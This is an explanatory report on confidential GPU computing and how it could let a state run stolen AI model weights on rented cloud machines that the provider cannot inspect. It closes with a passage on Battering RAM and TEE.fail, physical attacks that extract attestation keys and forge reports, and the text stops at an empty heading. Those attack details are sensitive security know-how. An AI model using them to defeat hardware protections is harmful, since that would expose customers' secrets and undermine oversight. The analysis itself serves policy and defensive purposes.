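# Confidential computing as a way for cloud renters to hide which model they run

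## Stolen weights on a machine whose owner cannot look inside

Confidential computing uses hardware protections to let a customer run software on someone else's computer without letting the computer's owner read the data inside. Cloud companies sell it mainly to organisations with sensitive records, such as hospitals and banks. Since 2023 it has also covered the graphics processors (GPUs) that run large AI models, so an AI developer can place a valuable model on rented machines without revealing it to their owner. The same protection would cover a stolen model. A government that had copied the files of a leading foreign model could rent machines abroad and run the model there, and the company that owns them could not directly see what it was hosting.

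### What a provider can normally see

A large AI model consists of its weights, which are a very long list of numbers, and its architecture, a much shorter description of how to combine those numbers. Training sets the weights. Inference means running the finished model to get answers. The largest models of 2025 had between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Pattern Labs, a security firm, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

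A thief would want a model's weights because copying them avoids the expense of training, along with the data collection and research behind it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief would still need the architecture and computing power for inference. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, because it is small enough for an engineer to memorise and a thief might also work it out from the structure of the weights. RAND estimated in 2024 that inference cost less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). But that is only the running cost for someone who already has suitable machines, and a state that export rules keep from buying the best chips may not have them.

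Whoever holds the stolen weights could run them on machines rented from a cloud provider, which owns the machines and calls its customers tenants. A program called the hypervisor divides each physical machine into virtual machines, each of which looks to its tenant like a separate computer. The hypervisor belongs to the provider and runs underneath everything the tenant does.

Tenants commonly encrypt their files in storage and their traffic on the network, but a program has to decrypt data into memory before it can work on it. *Hardware-Enabled Security* (Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, describes memory in traditional machines as unencrypted while an application is using it. IBM (2024) lists memory dumps, which are wholesale copies of a machine's memory, and compromised administrator accounts among the ways to access it. The chipmaker NVIDIA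 warns in its guide, *Confidential Computing for AI*, that the host operating system, the hypervisor or an administrator with full privileges could inspect or extract a model. An administrator could therefore find out which model was running in an ordinary virtual machine by copying and inspecting its memory, though a contract may forbid this and there is usually no reason to try.

### Confidential computing, the TEE and attestation

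The usual definition comes from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body of hardware vendors, cloud providers and software developers. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) defines confidential computing as protecting data in use, meaning data that a processor is working on at that moment, through "computation in a hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment". The definition is not limited to the cloud or to one kind of processor.

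A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is an area of a machine that the hardware isolates from the rest. The Confidential Computing Consortium expects a TEE to prevent outsiders from viewing or changing the data inside it and from changing the program. These outsiders can include the hypervisor, system administrators, the service provider and the owner of the infrastructure. Older security models generally counted a machine's owner as trusted, whereas this one allows for "adversarial owners". A confidential virtual machine is a whole virtual machine that runs inside a TEE.

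Attestation lets a remote person or service, called the verifier, check that a TEE is genuine. The verifier sends a fresh challenge. A trusted component in the hardware then gathers measurements, which are cryptographic fingerprints of the machine's software and settings, and signs them together with the challenge. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with the values it expected. In a normal rental, the verifier acts for the tenant, who wants to know that the machine is safe before sending it any secrets.

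### Three parties, and one changed fact

Pattern Labs and Anthropic apply these tools to AI inference, which in their account typically involves three parties:

- The model owner, usually the organisation that trained the model, wants its weights and architecture to stay secret without having to trust anybody else.
- The data owner, who sends questions and receives answers, wants the same for those questions and answers.
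- The service provider wants to host the model while assuring the other two that it cannot get at their secrets.

These wishes are hard to reconcile because inference needs the weights and the questions together in readable form. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but the paper describes them as too immature for models of this size. It instead makes both readable inside the TEE. In the paper's reference design, the model owner encrypts the weights and puts the file in storage. A program inside the TEE fetches the file and sends a signed attestation document to a key server, which the model owner may run on its own premises. If the document passes the check, the server returns the decryption key in a form that only that TEE can open. The provider relays encrypted traffic and never holds the readable weights.

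If the tenant in the model owner's place is a thief, every step works as before. The thief controls the key server and decides which machines may have the key. The provider cannot read the file it stores or inspect the machine it hosts. The hardware does not check whether the tenant trained the model or copied it from somebody else's server; the tenant needs only the weights and the key. The developer who trained the model holds no key and receives no attestation documents. If it asked the provider to check for its model, the provider could truthfully answer that it has no way to look.

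Attestation, a signed statement of what the machine is running, helps the provider very little in this design. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that the program in the TEE be a generic loader that runs whatever weights the model owner supplies, so that one program can serve many models. They also want its source code open to audit by everybody involved. A provider could therefore read the code, confirm by attestation that the machine is running exactly that code, and still not know whose model is inside, because the weights arrive later and the measurements of the program do not cover them. A provider that rents out only virtual machines and GPUs is in a worse position, because the tenant also builds the inference service and the provider may never have seen the code.

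The omission is understandable. The paper counts a party as a threat if it could gain access to another party's secrets. NVIDIA adds the provider's concern that a tenant's software might contain malicious code or try to gain extra privileges on the cluster. A tenant with stolen weights doesn't need to do either, since the theft happened earlier and elsewhere, and the tenant now only pays its bill and runs its program.

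A provider with the machine in its own building may have ways around this protection that the design does not cover. The Confidential Computing Consortium says that there is no absolute security, and it leaves long, invasive physical attacks on the chip out of scope.

### Why dropping the technology would be a bad trade

Cloud providers could prevent renters from hiding stolen weights this way by no longer offering confidential GPUs, but that would remove one of the main defences that security experts recommend against the theft of weights in the first place. Ordinary customers would also object, though this is a less serious problem. Microsoft sells its version as a way to keep data from unauthorised access "including from the cloud operator", and NVIDIA writes that in many cases regulation requires confidential computing in fields such as healthcare and finance. Both companies have a product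 to sell, so a regulator need not accept without evidence that such requirements are common.

RAND sorts protection for model weights into five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop. SL3 is for criminal syndicates and insiders. The top two are about states:

- SL4 is a system that can likely thwart "most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions". These attackers include many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored hacking groups, and the most capable countries can run operations of this kind more than 100 times a year.
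- SL5 is a system for which one could plausibly make the same claim about most "top-priority operations" of the strongest institutions, meaning the handful of targets on which the most capable states concentrate their effort.

RAND's list for SL4 includes confidential computing "when available", and SL5 includes everything in SL4. According to a summary by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the TEE must resist physical attack, the key that encrypts the weights must originate and stay inside the TEE, and the code must be fixed, audited and signed beforehand. RAND's experts disagreed widely about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against anybody, while others thought no system would seriously hinder the strongest states. They agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the next step for protecting weights, although RAND described it in mid-2024 as not yet ready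 for production.

The levels are still in use, and the industry is some way from meeting them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft describes an attacker comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. It calls for confidential computing features in the AI chips themselves and identifies gaps in current products. For example, NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depend on a TEE in the accompanying central processor for part of their isolation, and commercial designs exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees.

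Lisa Thiergart of the task force estimated in an undated talk, *Security*, that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. This is one informed person's guess, and the labs do not publish their security levels. If it is roughly right, a capable state trying to steal frontier weights would have faced defences designed to stop criminals.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes another way to protect a model in use, which is to run it in a purpose-built SL5 facility, and argues that proven technology is enough to build one today. But limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make these facilities suitable mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A company serving a model to the general public from rented machines would still want confidential computing.

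Taking confidential GPUs off the market would thus make it harder to hide stolen weights, but it would also make weights easier to steal. That looks like a bad tradeoff, particularly since an ordinary virtual machine exposes a thief only if somebody looks inside. The argument shows that AI developers need this protection for their own models, but not that any tenant should be able to rent confidential GPUs in large numbers with no questions asked. Many of the possible policies fall between those two positions.

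### The scenario and the public record

Providers, regulators and investigators face two questions. Could a state run stolen frontier weights on a foreign cloud without anybody there noticing? And which choices in hardware design, rental terms or law would let authorities with a lawful reason find out, while preserving honest tenants' privacy? Going unnoticed would be hard because, although confidential computing hides the model and the data, the tenant still needs an account and a means of payment, and the machines still draw power and send traffic.

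No case of a state running stolen frontier weights on confidential cloud hardware is publicly known. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Both reports describe public leaks, not secret theft by a government. In 2023, an intruder reportedly took design details of OpenAI's technology from a staff forum, but ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* says no algorithms or training data are believed to have been exposed.

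The closest recent case involves Fireworks AI, an American company that hosts models for other businesses. On 6 October 2026 it discovered unauthorised use of internal credentials, and at first it reported no sign of access to customers' models or datasets. On 24 October intruders came in through a cloud supplier, reached the company's development machines and ran their own workload on them. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) reports that by November Fireworks had confirmed access to some customers' datasets and to incomplete model weights. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that investigators attributed the first breach to a well-known criminal group with financial motives. The case shows that outsiders can get at weights on a hosting company's systems, but no state is known to have been involved, and an incomplete set of weights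 may not run.

Weight theft is also different from distillation, which *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) describes as capturing one model's outputs to train a different model. US agencies accused Chinese AI companies of distillation in September 2026.

The lack of a known case may not be very reassuring. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A theft of weights by such a state could easily stay secret too, and if the thief then ran the model on confidential hardware, the provider would have difficulty discovering it.

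## How a confidential GPU session is set up and what it hides

The degree of difficulty depends on which parts of the machine the hardware makes inaccessible to its owner, and when during the rental it does so. NVIDIA has built confidential computing into three generations of data-centre GPU: Hopper (which includes the H100), Blackwell and Rubin. An H100 can't provide the protection without a confidential virtual machine on the computer's main processor (CPU), according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026). For that study, researchers at IBM and Ohio State University reconstructed much of NVIDIA's undocumented design by experiment.

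### The virtual machine starts

The CPU must support confidential virtual machines through either Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) or AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging (SEV-SNP). In *AMD SEV-SNP*, Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) describe AMD's version in detail and consider it to differ from Intel's mainly in naming and firmware rather than basic structure.

On an AMD machine, a security processor on the CPU chip generates a random encryption key for each new virtual machine. It passes the key to the memory controller over a connection that the hypervisor cannot access. The controller encrypts the virtual machine's data before sending it to the memory chips and decrypts it when it returns, so the data is readable only inside the CPU. An administrator who copies the machine's memory gets ciphertext, whereas in an ordinary rental the copy would expose the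 model.

The hypervisor still takes over from the virtual machine constantly, for example to handle a disk request, and each time the CPU first encrypts the contents of the virtual machine's registers. The hardware also detects attempts to swap memory pages, replay old ones or map them to the wrong place. Older versions of AMD's SEV didn't detect these attempts, so NVIDIA recommends SEV-SNP instead.

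The security processor also hashes the virtual machine's initial image (the software it starts from) and keeps the result, called the launch measurement, for attestation. The measurement identifies the software but doesn't show whether it is trustworthy. Asad and colleagues point out that if somebody has put a backdoor in the image, the hardware will measure the backdoored image just as accurately.

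TDX also covers a whole virtual machine, but neither technology protects data once it leaves protected memory. Tenants have to encrypt their own disks and network traffic, and Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) note in *Confidential LLM Inference* that TDX does not encrypt disks automatically. A careless tenant could therefore rent a confidential machine and still leave the weights on a disk that the provider can read. A state service that had put effort into stealing the weights would probably avoid this mistake.

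### The GPU boots signed firmware

The provider, not the tenant, puts the GPU into confidential mode. *Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023), a talk by engineers from NVIDIA and Microsoft, describes the steps. The provider's software writes the chosen mode to a small memory chip attached to the GPU, then resets the GPU because the mode cannot change while the GPU is running. After the reset, the GPU's firmware wipes the memory and any keys left from the last session. It then puts a firewall around most of the GPU's memory before opening the connection to the rest of the machine.

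The GPU runs only firmware signed by NVIDIA, so a provider cannot load its own firmware to secretly copy the tenant's data. The signature checks start with the root of trust, a key and circuitry built into the chip that all later checks depend on. Each piece of firmware must pass a check before it can run, and the hardware then prevents changes to it until the next reset. The same rule applies to firmware that the NVIDIA driver in the tenant's virtual machine sends to the GPU after that machine has started.

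Gu and colleagues tested the firewall on an H100. Their program acted as a hostile administrator and read the GPU's entire 16-megabyte control space four bytes at a time, in about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned a value and most of the others returned an error. With confidential mode on, 99.78% returned zero, and only 1,042 locations returned a nonzero value. Some of these locations presumably let the provider manage the card, but NVIDIA has not published what they all do, and the researchers asked it to.

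### Driver and GPU set up their keys

The PCIe connection between the CPU and the GPU runs through hardware the provider controls, so the driver in the virtual machine and a processor on the GPU begin with a Diffie-Hellman exchange. Each sends the other a number computed from its own secret. Both can then calculate the same master secret, but an eavesdropper who recorded the entire exchange cannot. The two sides use the master secret to derive separate keys for different kinds of traffic. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys for an H100, 32 of which belong to the engines that move data in bulk.

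The encryption method, AES-GCM with 256-bit keys, also gives each message a tag that shows whether anyone has altered it. Both ends count messages, so a recorded message fails the check if someone resends it.

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the hardware destroys these keys at the end of the session, when the virtual machine closes or the GPU resets. If suspicion arises after the rental has ended, investigators will have nothing left in the GPU to examine, and any encrypted traffic the provider recorded will be of little use without the keys.

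### The tenant checks two attestation reports

So far, the tenant has only the provider's word that the machine is in confidential mode. To check, the tenant collects one report from the CPU and another from the GPU. The CPU's report contains the launch measurement. On AMD machines, the security processor signs this report with a key that traces back to fuses set during manufacture.

The GPU's report rests on an identity key that NVIDIA burns into each chip at the factory. During start-up, the GPU combines its built-in secret with measurements of its firmware to produce a further key for signing attestation reports, and the identity key vouches for that signing key. Gu and colleagues traced what happens when a verifier inside the tenant's virtual machine checks an H100:

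1. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates that leads from the GPU's signing key up to NVIDIA's root certificate. It replaces the root certificate with a copy of its own, in case somebody has tampered with the driver that supplied it.
2. It checks the signatures and asks an NVIDIA online service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
3. It requests the GPU's report and checks the signature on that too.
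4. It reads the driver and firmware versions from the report, obtains NVIDIA's reference values for those versions, and compares them with the report's 64 measurement records.
5. If everything matches, the tenant can mark the GPU as ready.

In full confidential mode, the driver accepts no work until someone marks the GPU as ready. The tenant can also do this by hand, as NVIDIA (2025) acknowledged in its release notes, so the hardware does not force anyone to complete the checks.

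Tenants can have the checking done outside the rented machine. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes the company's remote service, which examines the CPU and GPU evidence together. In the Microsoft design that Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud presented, software in the virtual machine can add the GPU's measurements to the virtual machine's own attestation record, so a developer can verify both remotely.

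Attestation normally provides information to the tenant, and the provider learns almost nothing about the workload from it. The GPU measurements listed in the 2023 talk cover items such as security fuses, firmware, firewall settings and the GPU's mode. The report also includes details such as the GPU type and driver version. None of this describes the tenant's model. The CPU's launch measurement identifies the tenant's starting software, but only as a hash. To interpret it, a provider would need a copy of the report and a list of known images. The weights arrive after launch, so the measurement doesn't cover them.

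Nertney and Mandakolathur advise providers to run their own attestation before creating any virtual machines. This check assures the provider that its GPUs are genuine and correctly configured, but it cannot measure the tenant's program, which is not yet present. To learn what a tenant is running, a provider would have to require evidence from the tenant, for instance as a condition of the rental.

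NVIDIA may learn slightly more than the provider does. Its online service receives a query about a particular GPU's certificate, so the company could record that someone attested that GPU and when, but not which model was running on it.

### The key service releases the key

Once the reports pass, a key service controlled by the tenant sends the virtual machine the key that decrypts the weights, as in the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic. NVIDIA calls this component a Key Broker Service in its software for confidential containers, which package individual programs with the same protection.

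The exchange usually happens once, at start-up, although NVIDIA advises tenants to repeat attestation regularly. After the exchange, the tenant's program decrypts the weights inside the virtual machine and must then send them to the GPU.

### The weights travel through a bounce buffer

A confidential virtual machine blocks every attached device, including the GPU, from its private memory. The driver therefore passes data through a bounce buffer, a region of shared memory that both the virtual machine and the GPU can access. The provider can read this buffer too, so it must hold only ciphertext.

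To send a block of weights or a prompt to the GPU, the driver encrypts it with a session key and writes the result to the buffer. An engine in the GPU copies the encrypted data, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it behind the firewall. To return an answer, the GPU encrypts it into the buffer and the driver decrypts it in the virtual machine's private memory.

Independent evidence for this step is limited. Gu and colleagues found six routes by which data moves between an H100 and its virtual machine. They could examine only five, which mostly carry commands, error reports and memory management, and found that some supporting information was exposed. For example, the headers of certain messages were readable, and the time a transfer took could reveal its size. Weights and prompts travel by the sixth route, through closed-source NVIDIA software. The researchers saw that software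 fetch the relevant encryption keys and inferred that it encrypts bulk data as NVIDIA describes, an inference they called reasoned speculation. It is probably right, since an unencrypted copy of the weights in shared memory would defeat the purpose of the product, but outsiders have not been able to confirm it in the code.

Bounce buffers also mean extra copying and encryption in software. The intended replacement uses two standards:

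- TDISP (TEE Device Interface Security Protocol) lets a confidential virtual machine verify a device and then admit it to the trusted environment, after which the GPU can read the virtual machine's private memory directly.
- IDE (Integrity and Data Encryption) is hardware encryption of the PCIe connection itself, so that a probe on the connection picks up only ciphertext.

The CPU, the GPU and any PCIe switch between them must all support these standards. It is less clear whether tenants can use them yet. Nertney and Mandakolathur, within one paper, describe direct access both as an option for Blackwell GPUs with compatible CPUs and software and as something for the future. Gu and colleagues report that NVIDIA's release notes for a later version of the software, driver 590, list only bounce buffers for both Hopper and Blackwell, not direct access. Linux gained its first support for PCIe encryption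 and device authentication in February 2026, with more to follow.

The change would matter to an overseer mainly because the provider can watch a shared buffer and see when data moves and roughly how much, even if the contents are encrypted. Direct access would remove the buffer, but traffic would still cross the provider's hardware.

### "Encrypted GPU memory" is often wrong

Confidential computing encrypts the memory attached to the CPU. The H100's own memory, called high-bandwidth memory, sits in the same package as the GPU's processor and is protected by means other than encryption. Descriptions of confidential GPUs tend to suggest that everything in the machine is encrypted. NVIDIA, for example, writes that the technology "encrypts and protects data during execution".

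Most of the H100's memory forms what NVIDIA calls the compute protected region. Firewalls stop the CPU and neighbouring GPUs from reading this region, and the engines that carry data out of it must encrypt the data first. A small part of the memory lies outside the firewall and holds encrypted commands and transfers. Data inside the region is unencrypted. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud write that because the region is secured, the GPU can work on the data at the memory's full rate. Gu and colleagues also write that code and data must be in plaintext in the GPU's memory while it works on them.

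Encrypting the GPU's memory and guarding it with a firewall both shut out an administrator who has only software access. The difference could matter if an attacker has physical access to the machine. Encrypted memory would give that person only ciphertext, but a firewall doesn't protect against access through routes it doesn't guard. Reaching the H100's memory would mean opening the chip's package, which NVIDIA's security guarantees do not cover and which would very likely destroy the chip.

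Published accounts do not quite agree on whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention in passing keys that encrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories", which suggests that GPU memory is encrypted, but when they explain how the GPU protects data, they describe encrypting data that enters or leaves it. In release notes from the same month, NVIDIA states that one Blackwell product, the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, encrypts traffic between the GPU and its external memory chips. The entry for the B200, the Blackwell GPU for large AI systems, has no such statement. The independent tests by Gu and colleagues covered only the H100.

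The B200's memory is probably unencrypted, like the H100's, because NVIDIA would have had good reason to advertise encryption if it had added it to its flagship GPU. But this is only an inference from NVIDIA's silence, so a provider or regulator that needs to know should get the answer from NVIDIA in writing.

Public descriptions of Rubin leave the same gap. NVIDIA writes that its Vera Rubin system protects "GPU execution, memory, and register states" but doesn't explain how it protects the memory. VentureBeat reports that the system encrypts every bus (the connections that carry data between components), but doesn't make clear whether this includes the short connection between a GPU's processor and the memory in its own package.

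### How many GPUs fit in one protected domain

A large model often needs more memory than one GPU has, so its weights must be spread over several GPUs. These GPUs constantly exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. The protection is useful for such a model only if it covers all of the GPUs, and the three generations differ most in this respect.

In 2023, Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud presented a design in which Hopper GPUs would encrypt whatever they sent each other over NVLink. NVIDIA dropped that encryption to improve performance and later released Protected PCIe instead, which places eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them in one confidential virtual machine. It encrypts traffic to the CPU but not traffic between GPUs. The tenant can attest the switches as well as the GPUs. Protected PCIe works only on NVIDIA's air-cooled eight-GPU Hopper systems, and the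 tenant has to take all eight GPUs.

Blackwell GPUs have circuitry that encrypts NVLink traffic at close to full speed, but the software to use it came later than the chip. This is why two NVIDIA documents from August 2025 seem to disagree. Nertney and Mandakolathur wrote that a confidential virtual machine could have up to eight Blackwell GPUs with encrypted links, while NVIDIA's release notes listed a limit of one, described as temporary. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user who could not get eight GPUs to work was told to wait for an upcoming release, and later confirmed that eight B200s were running with full NVLink encryption on driver 590. NVIDIA now lists up to eight GPUs for both the B200 and the newer B300. Anyone assessing a provider's confidential service therefore needs to know the driver version as well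 as the chip.

Vera Rubin NVL72, which NVIDIA announced in January 2026, is a much bigger step. NVIDIA describes the full rack as a single security domain of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, including the connections between them. Patrizio (2026) reports in *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services* that the cloud provider CoreWeave had it available by 1 October. It is unclear from the announcement whether CoreWeave also offers the whole rack in confidential mode.

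| Generation | GPU memory | Links between GPUs | Largest protected domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100) | Closed to outside access, unencrypted | Unencrypted in the eight-GPU mode | 8 GPUs |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | Closed to outside access; no clear statement on encryption | Encrypted by hardware | 8 GPUs |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Described as protected; method not stated | Encrypted | 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs |

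### Why the diagnostic tools go dark

GPUs contain performance counters, which measure how a program behaves as it runs. Developers use them to find out why their code is slow, but someone outside the virtual machine, such as the cloud provider, could also use them to infer what is running inside. A GPU in full confidential mode therefore switches the counters off.

Confidential mode also restricts other ways to access the GPU. Server motherboards usually carry a second, small computer with its own network connection, which technicians use to manage the machine remotely. They can use it to update firmware, control the power, and read a GPU's temperature and performance counters. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs block any such access to tenant data and limit the rest to anonymous information about the card's health. Confidential mode also disables JTAG, a standard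 interface for debugging electronic components.

Developers need counters, so NVIDIA provides a separate development mode where the counters work. The two NVIDIA accounts of this mode differ. In 2023, Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud described the protections as off, whereas Nertney and Mandakolathur wrote in 2025 that encryption stays on and only the counters become accessible.

Attestation can stop a provider from observing a tenant by starting the GPU in development mode. The attestation report shows the mode and the check fails, so the key service would withhold the key to the weights. A tenant who skipped attestation might not notice, because, according to NVIDIA, a GPU in development mode is already marked as ready and will start work without any check.

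### What the provider keeps

These systems are designed to keep data secret from the provider, not to prevent it from refusing service. Asad and colleagues point out that nobody can guarantee availability against an adversary who controls the power switch. The hypervisor decides when the virtual machine runs and how much memory it gets, and can pause or end the machine at any moment. It can also take a snapshot, but the snapshot contains ciphertext. Nertney and Mandakolathur similarly say that NVIDIA's guarantees don't cover a hypervisor that cuts off the tenant's network or disconnects power to the GPU.

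A provider can stop a workload without knowing what it is, but doing so destroys the contents of the GPU's memory. If the provider guesses wrong, it has cut off an honest customer and has no evidence to justify the decision.

The balance also depends on the type of rental. On 21 October 2026, Jiemian News reported that NVIDIA had launched Confidential Bare Metal, which lets developers of frontier models run sensitive workloads on dedicated servers in other companies' clouds. NVIDIA writes that the model owner operates and verifies the environment itself, with the infrastructure provider outside the trust boundary. A bare-metal server normally doesn't run the provider's hypervisor, so the provider would presumably lose control over scheduling and keep control only through the power supply, the network connection and the contract. NVIDIA intends the product for AI developers with valuable models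 to protect, and providers would need to decide who else may use it.

For a rented confidential virtual machine, the position is as follows.

| | What the provider can do | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| **Hidden from the provider** | | |
| Model weights | Cannot read them in memory or on the way to the GPU | The tenant must encrypt the stored file |
| Code | Cannot read it while it runs | The provider may have handled the image that the machine started from |
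| Prompts | Cannot read them during processing | The tenant must encrypt them on the network |
| Outputs | Cannot read them during processing | The tenant must encrypt them on the network |
| **Still under the provider's control** | | |
| Launch | Decides whether the machine starts, on which hardware and in which GPU mode | Attestation reveals a changed image or the wrong mode to the tenant |
| Scheduling | Can pause, slow or end the virtual machine | Snapshots contain only ciphertext |
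| Network | Can limit or cut the connection | Cannot read traffic that the tenant has encrypted |
| Power | Can switch off the machine or reset the GPU | A reset erases the GPU's memory and session keys |

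## How far the protection holds against the provider itself

A determined provider can sometimes read the data inside a confidential machine. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA built their products to withstand a hostile hypervisor, but researchers have found flaws that let one bypass the protection. The companies also assume that whoever has custody of a server won't tamper with it while it is running. In autumn 2025, two groups of researchers published cheap attacks that use such tampering to defeat the protection.

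### What the vendors assume about the provider

In most clouds, the same company operates the hypervisor and guards the building. Asad and colleagues explain that under AMD's security model, this company is untrusted as operator of the hypervisor but trusted as physical host. This trust covers only invasive attacks on a running machine, such as tapping the memory connection, disturbing the voltage to cause errors, or opening the chip's package. A technician who handles a switched-off machine is untrusted.

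Under NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, people with privileged access to the host, the network or the data centre should not be able to see model weights or keys "through normal platform control", but NVIDIA similarly offers no protection against physical attacks or side channels (unintended signals, such as timing, that reveal something about a hidden computation). NVIDIA also excludes tenant-side weaknesses, such as vulnerable inference code or an application that logs its own data.

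Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that physical access is exactly what such products are supposed to guard against. Asad and colleagues instead regard the recent attacks as confirmation that AMD was right to treat physical attacks as out of scope. This disagreement over what customers should expect matters less to an overseer than the fact that Intel and AMD don't promise to keep a tenant's secrets from a provider that modifies its own servers.

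### The same data gives the same ciphertext

Both attacks exploit the way server processors encrypt memory. The processor combines the encryption key with the data's address, so identical data at two addresses produces different ciphertexts. But if a program writes the same value to the same address twice, the ciphertext is the same. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, identifies this as a major root cause of both attacks.

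Someone watching the memory traffic can tell when a value repeats. If only a few values are possible, the watcher can work out which ciphertext stands for which value. Someone who can also interfere with the traffic can put back an old ciphertext, and the processor may accept it as current.

Intel once sold a version for personal computers that produced a different ciphertext at every write. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) explain in *TEE.fail* that Intel dropped this feature from the server version so that protected memory could grow from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. The old design would not suit AI work, because a model with hundreds of billions of weights is far too big for 512 megabytes.

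### Battering RAM and TEE.fail

Each attack uses an interposer, a small circuit that sits between the processor and a memory module.

| | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | September 2025 | October 2025 |
| Type of memory | DDR4 | DDR5, the newer standard |
| Intel processors | 3rd generation Xeon | 4th and 5th generation Xeon, Xeon 6 |
| AMD processors | Servers with SEV-SNP and DDR4 | Servers with SEV-SNP, including Zen 5 |
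| Reported cost of equipment | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |

Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM. In 2024, the same team had published BadRAM, an attack that made one piece of memory appear at two addresses, and AMD responded by adding a check for such duplicates at start-up. Battering RAM's interposer behaves normally during that check. It can later redirect protected addresses to places the attacker controls, which lets the attacker corrupt encrypted memory or replay old contents (The Hacker News, 2025). The researchers extracted sensitive information from protected servers this way, and KU Leuven says the attack leaves no trace.

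On Intel machines, Battering RAM affects SGX, an older technology that protects individual programs instead of whole virtual machines. TEE.fail is more relevant to rented GPUs because it also works against TDX.

Chuang and colleagues, from Georgia Tech, Purdue and a private company, built their interposer from secondhand equipment with tweezers and a soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. The attack also required control of the host's operating system, which would be a serious obstacle for an outsider, but the provider already has it.

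On Intel servers, researchers extracted a key used to authenticate the machine's attestation reports, even though Intel's checks rated the machine as fully up to date. With this key they could sign reports for protected machines that didn't exist. On an AMD Zen 5 server, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD's ciphertext hiding feature stops the hypervisor from seeing encrypted memory, but it doesn't stop someone monitoring the physical connection to memory.

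Unmitigated Risk, a blog with a timeline of TEE attacks, lists AMD attestation keys among the things TEE.fail extracted. In their own summary, the researchers claim to have extracted only Intel's. The difference matters because Intel's attestation keys pass through main memory, where an interposer can observe them, while AMD's security processor signs reports inside the chip.

Neither AMD nor Intel plans to fix the weakness in existing processors. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), its reply to Battering RAM, announces no mitigations because the attack is outside the published threat model. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same answer to TEE.fail. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains the company's earlier position that such attacks are out of scope. Intel also told the researchers that it can't fix the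 memory encryption by updating the processor's internal code. Chuang and colleagues therefore expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. CyberInsider reports that they notified NVIDIA, Intel and AMD before publication.

### Why an attack on the CPU also affects the GPU

NVIDIA's GPU protection depends on the CPU's. The confidential virtual machine configures the GPU and holds the tenant's data before the GPU receives it, so Gu and colleagues conclude that anyone who compromises the virtual machine effectively undermines the GPU's protection too.

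Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this without breaking into a GPU. They presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from one computer as if it came from another, together with a forged Intel report. Two applications, one of them a chat interface for a language model, accepted the evidence while running with no TEE protection. According to SecurityWeek, the extracted keys let an attacker run AI workloads outside the protected environment.

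If a tenant is running stolen weights, a forged report might cause the tenant's key service to send the key to a machine the provider can read. The service usually sends the key only at start-up, so a provider that became suspicious halfway through a rental would probably have to wait until the tenant started another machine to try this.

Reading the weights directly from memory looks harder. Intel describes the TEE.fail technique as building a dictionary for "low entropy data", meaning data with few possible values. The signing keys were vulnerable because the signing calculation repeatedly looked up values in a small table, whereas a model's weights are billions of varied numbers. Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack, HyperTheft, as having extracted model weights by analysing ciphertext. But neither the KU Leuven team nor Chuang and colleagues recovered a large model from a confidential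 GPU. An interposer on the CPU's memory also doesn't give access to the GPU's own memory.

A technician would normally have to switch a server off to fit an interposer, which would end the tenant's session. A provider that wanted to watch a particular machine's memory would therefore need to have fitted one before the rental began.

### Attacks that need no physical access

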